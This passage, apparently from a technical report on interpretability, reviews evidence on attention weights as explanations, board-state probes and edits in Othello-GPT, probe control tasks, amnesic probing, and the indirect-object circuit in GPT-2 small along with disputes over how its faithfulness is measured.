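Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for other weights that reproduce the model's output. The search treats the weights as free numbers, although a trained part of the network computes them from the text, and it starts again for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that the search can reproduce a single number by adjusting 179 weights. They argued that showing other weights are a real alternative requires finding a whole model that produces such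 weights on every text.

They trained such a model. Its loss function rewards it for matching the original model's predictions and for having different attention weights:

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. On all four datasets tested, this produced models about as accurate as the original but with clearly different attention weights. However, the weights could not move as far as in the earlier per-text search without affecting the predictions. In one film review, that search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

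Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all, by fixing all attention weights to be equal and retraining. This made almost no difference on two news datasets (for example, an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.960 instead of 0.964), so they dropped these datasets as unsuitable for the debate. They then used the attention weights of various models to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too.

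| F1 score (1 is perfect) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
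| Word-by-word network, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relation between words and labels. They concede that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a prediction. In their view, attention can offer a plausible explanation even when that explanation is not uniquely faithful.

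### What the exchange settled

The two papers tested different claims. The word-by-word network shows that attention weights contain useful information about which words tend to matter for the task, but not how the original model computed its answer from those weights. The trained adversary shows that two models can produce the same outputs with different attention weights, much as the flag program and the difference program return the same number, but this does not make either model's attention a false account of its own computation.

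The simple shuffling experiment bears more directly on faithfulness. The explanation "The model called the review negative because it gave a high weight to 'waste'" implies that the prediction would change if the weight were moved to other words. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is wrong for that text, even though the model did multiply a hidden state by that weight. The diabetes results show that one has to check each text separately.

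Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that higher weights were associated with greater influence in some respects, but a gradient-based ranking often predicted the effect of changing a weight better than the weight's size did. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, and analyzes the question mathematically instead.

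Transformers have many attention heads in many layers, and in later layers the vectors a head combines already mix information from several words. Recent evidence gives no reason to trust raw weights more in these models. Chlenski and colleagues found in 2026 that attention patterns are very similar across open models but don't track which sentences affect the answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages over heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads, but the overall pattern did not separate success from failure. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal. A weight specifies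 how much a head takes from a position, but not what it takes or whether later layers use it.

### A transformer trained on Othello moves

Attention weights can be read directly from any transformer, but few of the other properties that interest researchers are given by a single value in the model. Researchers use probes to look for these properties in the activations. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue records of Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

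Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and White take turns placing a disc. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from sequences such as "E3, D3, C4", without being given the board, the disc colours or the rules. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games between human players. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for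 a model with random weights.

Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. The network could in principle have learned a long list of correlations between moves, or it could compute the board state from the moves and use it to find legal ones.

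### Reading the board with probes

To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the activations after a given layer. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the vector of activations and W is a matrix of learned coefficients. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), so it is a small neural network. They trained both kinds on activations from the two trained versions of Othello-GPT and from a copy with random weights. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes misclassified at the best layer.

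| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The errors for random weights are well below the 47% from calling every square empty. A random network scrambles the moves without erasing them, so a probe can still learn, for example, that a square is occupied if a player has moved there. The untrained copy therefore serves as a baseline, like the networks with random weights in the tests of saliency maps. Compared with the untrained copy, the linear probe's error was only 3 percentage points lower for the network trained on human games and 6 points lower for the one trained on random games, while the nonlinear probe's error was 16 and almost 24 points lower. Since the nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained copy, it could not have worked out the board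 from the moves by itself, and training had changed the activations in a way that made the board much easier to recover.

### Editing the board

A good probe result leaves open whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing a single square in the network's activations, for instance from white to black, while leaving the sequence of moves as it was. They adjusted the activations in small steps, following the gradient of the probe's loss, until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board B′:

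x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p is the probe, L its loss and α the step size. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer could partly restore the original colour from remaining information about the earlier state. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth through the last.

For each altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the N moves that the network scored highest, and counted every wrong inclusion and every omission as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 when they left the activations alone and 0.12 after they edited them. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them from similar games.

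Li and colleagues used the same edits to make a heat map of the discs a predicted move depends on. They changed the network's internal representation of each square in turn and recorded the effect on that move's probability. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares with a strong effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned which moves are good. Unlike a heat map of attention weights, this one shows the effects of changing the network's internal values.

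### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's failure that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probe had been trained to predict the wrong property. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, accuracy on the network trained on random legal games rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

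The labels matter because a linear probe cannot convert "current player's or opponent's" into "black or white". Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and p, and no such sum is always positive when m × p = 1 and always negative when m × p = −1. A nonlinear probe can learn the product, and it probably succeeded with black and white labels because it did this conversion itself. The network does not need that step, because the rules are the same for both players and a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent.

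The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than with the original method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

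Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a linear direction can help trace where information comes from. Nanda and colleagues did this for empty squares. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention module and 98.9% immediately after it. The first-layer heads add information about which squares have been played, in a direction nearly opposite to the one for "empty" (average cosine similarity −0.862). Some of these heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. The attention weights help explain the model here because the researchers also worked out what the heads add to the stream.

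*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports results from seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that different models learn similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result came from one unusual network or from how Li and colleagues trained their probes. The accuracy is evidence that the board is present in the models' internal values, but showing that a network uses it still depends on experiments that edit those values.

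### How much of the work the probe does

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe has to label each word of a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

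selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3% correctly but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 and its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. With just 10 hidden units, the nonlinear probe still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a common way to keep a model from memorising its data, did not reliably improve selectivity.

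Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer, or on an untrained network, can more easily identify the word and guess its usual tag, while a probe that does well on the second layer has to rely more on what the network has learned from context. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because the probe reached 96.3% on the untrained network.

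Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited. It does not prove that the information is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the choice of control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal model for the task is a pure memoriser, and the task does not look much like natural language.

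More recent work designs the control around the shortcut most likely to mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activation patching will succeed with a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

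### Removing the information

Control tasks and untrained networks help establish what the activations contain. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what a network uses. They removed a property from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured how much worse it did at that task.

They first trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the directions it used from each vector h. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (w · h)w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A new probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they repeated these steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the resulting vectors.

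Deleting many directions damages the model regardless of what they encode, so in a control experiment Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the final layer when the input includes the word BERT has to predict. Without deletion, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
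|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes easily detected the start and end of phrases, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more harm than the random control. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of deletion (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect information that the output layer does not use.

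To check whether they had deleted more than they intended, the researchers gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For part of speech, with 12 tags, accuracy recovered completely, so losing that information could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy rose only to 73.8%. Deleting them had removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, which leaves little information of any kind. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 4.67%, and so did deleting random directions. By the paper's own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

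In that setting, deleting the phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy, by at most 1.5 points. So a finding that a network does not use some information applies to a particular layer and task. For example, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues hold that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information. Othello-GPT shows that this inference can fail when only one kind of probe is tried. A linear probe for black and white did little better on it than on a network with random weights, although Othello-GPT was using the colours in the form of "mine" and "yours". A researcher who deleted what that probe could read might leave the "mine" and "yours" directions largely intact and wrongly conclude that colour does not matter.

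### Present information and used information

Information is present in a layer if a probe can recover it and controls rule out that the probe learned to compute it itself. The network uses the information if changing it changes the output in the way its meaning predicts. Information encoded only in a part of the activations that no later computation uses would still count as present, but changing it would not affect the output.

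Editing an internal value can also mislead. Suppose a network's output is u + ReLU(c − 5), and c is always between −1 and 1 on real inputs. The second term is then 0 on all real inputs, so c doesn't affect the output. But if an investigator sets c to 10, the output rises by 5, and c appears to matter. Using values that occur in real runs is safer, as is predicting the exact result of an edit beforehand. The Othello experiments used the second approach. The rules of the game determine which moves should become legal on the altered board, and an edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce those moves.

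Even when a network uses some information, an explanation based on it may be incomplete. The Othello edits suggest that the network first works out the board and then finds the legal moves. To check the order, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly and the earliest at which the network's highest-scoring moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This was still true when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

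Yet edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

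## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

The Othello edits showed that a network uses certain information, but they did not trace the whole route from input to output. Researchers who propose a circuit try to trace that route for one behaviour by naming the components and connections that carry it out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

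Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. To measure performance, they used the logit difference. A token's logit is its output score before the final softmax, and for this sentence

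logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56 over the sentences tested. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (e^3.56 ≈ 35). Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it does not measure whether the model predicts that a name should come next.

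### Seven classes of heads

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads do roughly this. The table lists them in the order information passes through the circuit. The word "went" matters only because it follows the first "John".

| Class (number of heads) | Position where it works | Attends mainly to | What it writes |
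|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads (2) | "went" | First "John" | Information that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token Heads (3) | Second "John" | First "John" | A signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction Heads (4) | Second "John" | "went" | The same kind of signal, by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads (4) | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that reduces later attention to "John" |
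| Name Mover Heads (3) | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (2) | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (8) | Final "to" | Varies | Little, unless the Name Mover Heads are missing |

Induction heads usually continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, they attend to B and make it more likely as the next token. In the IOI circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They also don't know why the circuit includes heads that lower the correct name's logit. They suggest that these heads may hedge the model's prediction, which would protect it from very confident mistakes.

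The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on a later component, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced that head's output with its output on a sentence with three random names. They held all other heads at their original values, so the change could reach the later component only through the residual stream and the MLPs. They recorded the later component's resulting input, then ran the model again with only that input changed. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the connection mattered.

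The Name Mover Heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual vector at a name, applied a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into token scores. For the Name Mover Heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

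The most informative experiment concerned the S-Inhibition Heads. Their output contains a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which marks where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced this output with output from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for an inverted signal. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This supports a claim about an intermediate step, because inverting the proposed signals reverses the model's preference, as expected from what they are thought to represent.

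### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured how well the circuit alone did the task. They replaced each ablated output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name is repeated. They preferred this to setting outputs to zero because later components may depend on a head's average output.

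Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. M∖K is the model with a set of heads K ablated, and C∖K is the circuit with the same heads ablated. The paper defines three criteria:

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality requires that for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

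The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the paper reports that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This is behavioural faithfulness, as this report uses the term. Unlike a fitted surrogate, the circuit consists of the network's own components, but the score compares only the average outputs. It does not test whether, for instance, the S-Inhibition Heads do what their name implies.

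A simpler circuit shows that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes every head that matters. It contained only the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Previous Token Heads, plus two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, even though it left out heads that affect the model's answer. The omitted heads included the Negative Name Mover Heads, which reduce performance, so leaving them out may explain part of the smaller gap.

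Completeness should expose such omissions. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. An account of just one would be perfectly faithful. But if an investigator ablates that circuit in both the account and the full model, the account has nothing left, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set combined two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The researchers could not explain what such mixtures had in common. The simpler circuit did equally badly in the greedy search but worse on random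 subsets and whole classes.

S-Inhibition Head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting from 0) illustrates the minimality test. When the researchers ablated all four S-Inhibition Heads, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. When they kept head 7.9 and ablated the other three, it was 0.92. The head therefore scores 0.68, or 19% of the full model's logit difference. Every head in the circuit passed, but some only just, with scores of about 1%.

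The formulas for the three criteria may not measure what the criteria's names suggest. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes cases in which all three give counterintuitive results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests, based on similar criteria, that don't require searching through possible circuits.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.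 The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-Inhibition Heads attending to the second "Mary", which the circuit does not explain.

The account is also incomplete because the experiments left the MLPs in place. Ablating any one of the MLPs after the first had little effect, but ablating all of these together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task by themselves.

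### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure depends on several choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what replacement value to use, which token positions to intervene at, whether to remove the original signal or restore it in a run on an altered input, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two had made the same choices.

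Wang and colleagues tested a larger IOI circuit than the one they described. The residual stream connects every head to all later components, but the proposed circuit includes only some of these connections, or edges. For example, it includes none directly from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, they left the unlisted edges between the remaining heads intact.

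Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations and reported the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from single prompts instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
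| Ablate at every token position, not only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Test only sentences that begin "When John and Mary" | Higher than for "When Mary and John" |

A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The researchers' online summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports an average of close to 150% for the edge test. They find this worrying because the edge test with specific positions best represents the circuit as proposed. They also report that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the original 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards wrong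 answers, and that a larger sample removes this effect.

The order of averaging affects the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

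This happened with the real circuit too. Its scores varied widely between prompts, and some exceeded 10,000%, which is possible when the full model's logit difference is close to 0. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits' outputs differed most from the full model's. The IOI circuit failed to behave like the model even on harmless sentences from the original task. An average score can therefore support a claim about the circuit's typical performance on the task, but not a claim that the circuit accounts for each answer.

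Some of the sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for all inputs. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information that the program needs. As a result, the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

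Miller and colleagues tested three automatic search methods that use or approximate resampling on this transformer. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the researchers defined it by resampling and had every method work on edges. The methods had seemed to fail in an earlier test, where other researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation.

The same choice arises for the IOI task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include everything that produces "Mary", including whatever determines that a name should come next. Replacing activations with averages over sentences of the same form preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. A commenter on the online summary pointed out that averages over ordinary web text would remove it, as zero ablation does, and the researchers agreed. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score therefore needs to specify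 the data behind the replacement values as well as the type of ablation. This would resolve disagreements about what counts as the task, but it would not make a circuit that is wrong on most individual prompts more accurate.

The choice of settings also affects which circuit a search finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the resampling, intervention, pruning and other settings together and obtained many different circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. No method consistently gave more stable results than the others. The paper recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

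### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for its absence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the strongest direct positive effect on the answer. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads contributed much more after the ablation. The Negative Name Mover Heads had a weaker negative effect, and the effect of one of them became positive.

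Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that it might come from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. Self-repair is not limited to the IOI task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on general training text and found it in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though later components sometimes more than made up for the lost head's effect.

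Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a measure of its size before the final matrix converts it into logits. Suppose the components together contribute 6 to the logit difference before this division, and the divisor is 2. The logit difference is then 3, and a head that contributes 2 of the 6 accounts for 1 of the 3. Removing the head lowers the total to 4, but it also makes the vector smaller, so the divisor might fall to 1.6, which gives a logit difference of 2.5. Ablation therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.5, half of the head's actual contribution, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda also found a mechanism they call Anti-Erasure, in which a few neurons make up for some of the lost effect.

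A small drop after ablation could therefore mean that the head does very little, or that it does a lot in the intact network but other components can replace it. An investigator can distinguish these cases by measuring the head's direct effect with all other heads frozen at their original values, as in path patching. The frozen heads can't compensate, so the result shows what the head contributes during the normal run. Ordinary ablation shows what would happen if the head were gone. The Name Mover Heads have a large direct effect but a small ablation effect, and both results are correct.

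### Patching a direction the network does not normally use

Self-repair can hide a component that matters, while patching part of an activation can make an unimportant component seem to matter. The danger arises when researchers look for the direction in activation space that represents a concept. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they take a run on one input with activation b, and a run on another with activation a, and replace b with

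b + (v · a − v · b)v

This gives b the other run's value along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the output can change as expected even if v doesn't represent the concept in the network's computation.

An activation with two numbers, (x, y), is enough to illustrate their argument. On real inputs, x is 1 when "John" comes first in the sentence and −1 when "Mary" does, but no later component responds to x. Later components respond to y, but y is always 0 on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the x direction disconnected and the y direction dormant.

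Patching from a = (1, 0) into b = (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). This changes y from 0 to 1, so the output can change as if the names had switched places. Because a and b differ in x, the patch activates a pathway that was inactive in both original runs. Replacing the whole activation instead gives (1, 0), which leaves y at 0 and the output unchanged.

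Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLPs. An MLP's second matrix maps the vector of neuron activations to a lower-dimensional one, so many directions in activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. Some of these are likely to correlate with any concept that passes through the layer. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts it by gradient descent until patching has the desired effect on the model's output. DAS can select a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, because such a mixture produces that effect.

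They found an example in the IOI task, where DAS produced a direction in an MLP's activations that seemed to encode the position of the names, although the MLP contributed negligibly to the circuit. They used DAS to find another direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

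Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in fact editing. Researchers can replace one fact in a model with another by slightly changing an MLP's weights. Patching along a single direction, they showed, is approximately equivalent to such a change, so the edit can succeed through a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the fact. This would explain earlier findings that these edits work about equally well whether or not the edited layer stores the fact.

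In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

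The two-number example shows why the definition is open to dispute. With w = (−1, 1)/√2, the value y equals (v · a + w · a)/√2 for any activation a. On real inputs, v · a and w · a are equal and opposite, so one can say that v and w both represent the order of the names and both affect the output, but normally cancel out. This is mathematically equivalent to the description with a disconnected and a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but think it implausible that networks contain such cancelling pairs in every MLP between two components that communicate. Their case against a particular direction thus relies partly on what else is known about the circuit, and a successful patch cannot settle the question. Replacing the whole component as well helps. If that has no effect, the component did not carry the difference between the two inputs in those runs, unless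 later components compensated.

### Why overlap with a known circuit is a poor test

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Testing each one by patching is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP) instead. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in the upstream component's output between two inputs by the gradient of the loss with respect to the downstream component's input. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the edges. Many researchers judged such methods by how much of a manually discovered circuit they recovered, and the IOI circuit became a standard reference.

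Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared this overlap with how well the resulting circuits performed. They corrupted every edge outside a circuit and calculated

faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on normal inputs and b′ its performance on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the model on corrupted inputs.

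The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the heads and other components in the reference IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the figure was 51%. Overlap gives every component equal weight, but a circuit can fail if one crucial connection is missing. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuit didn't work at all until it had about 1,000 edges.

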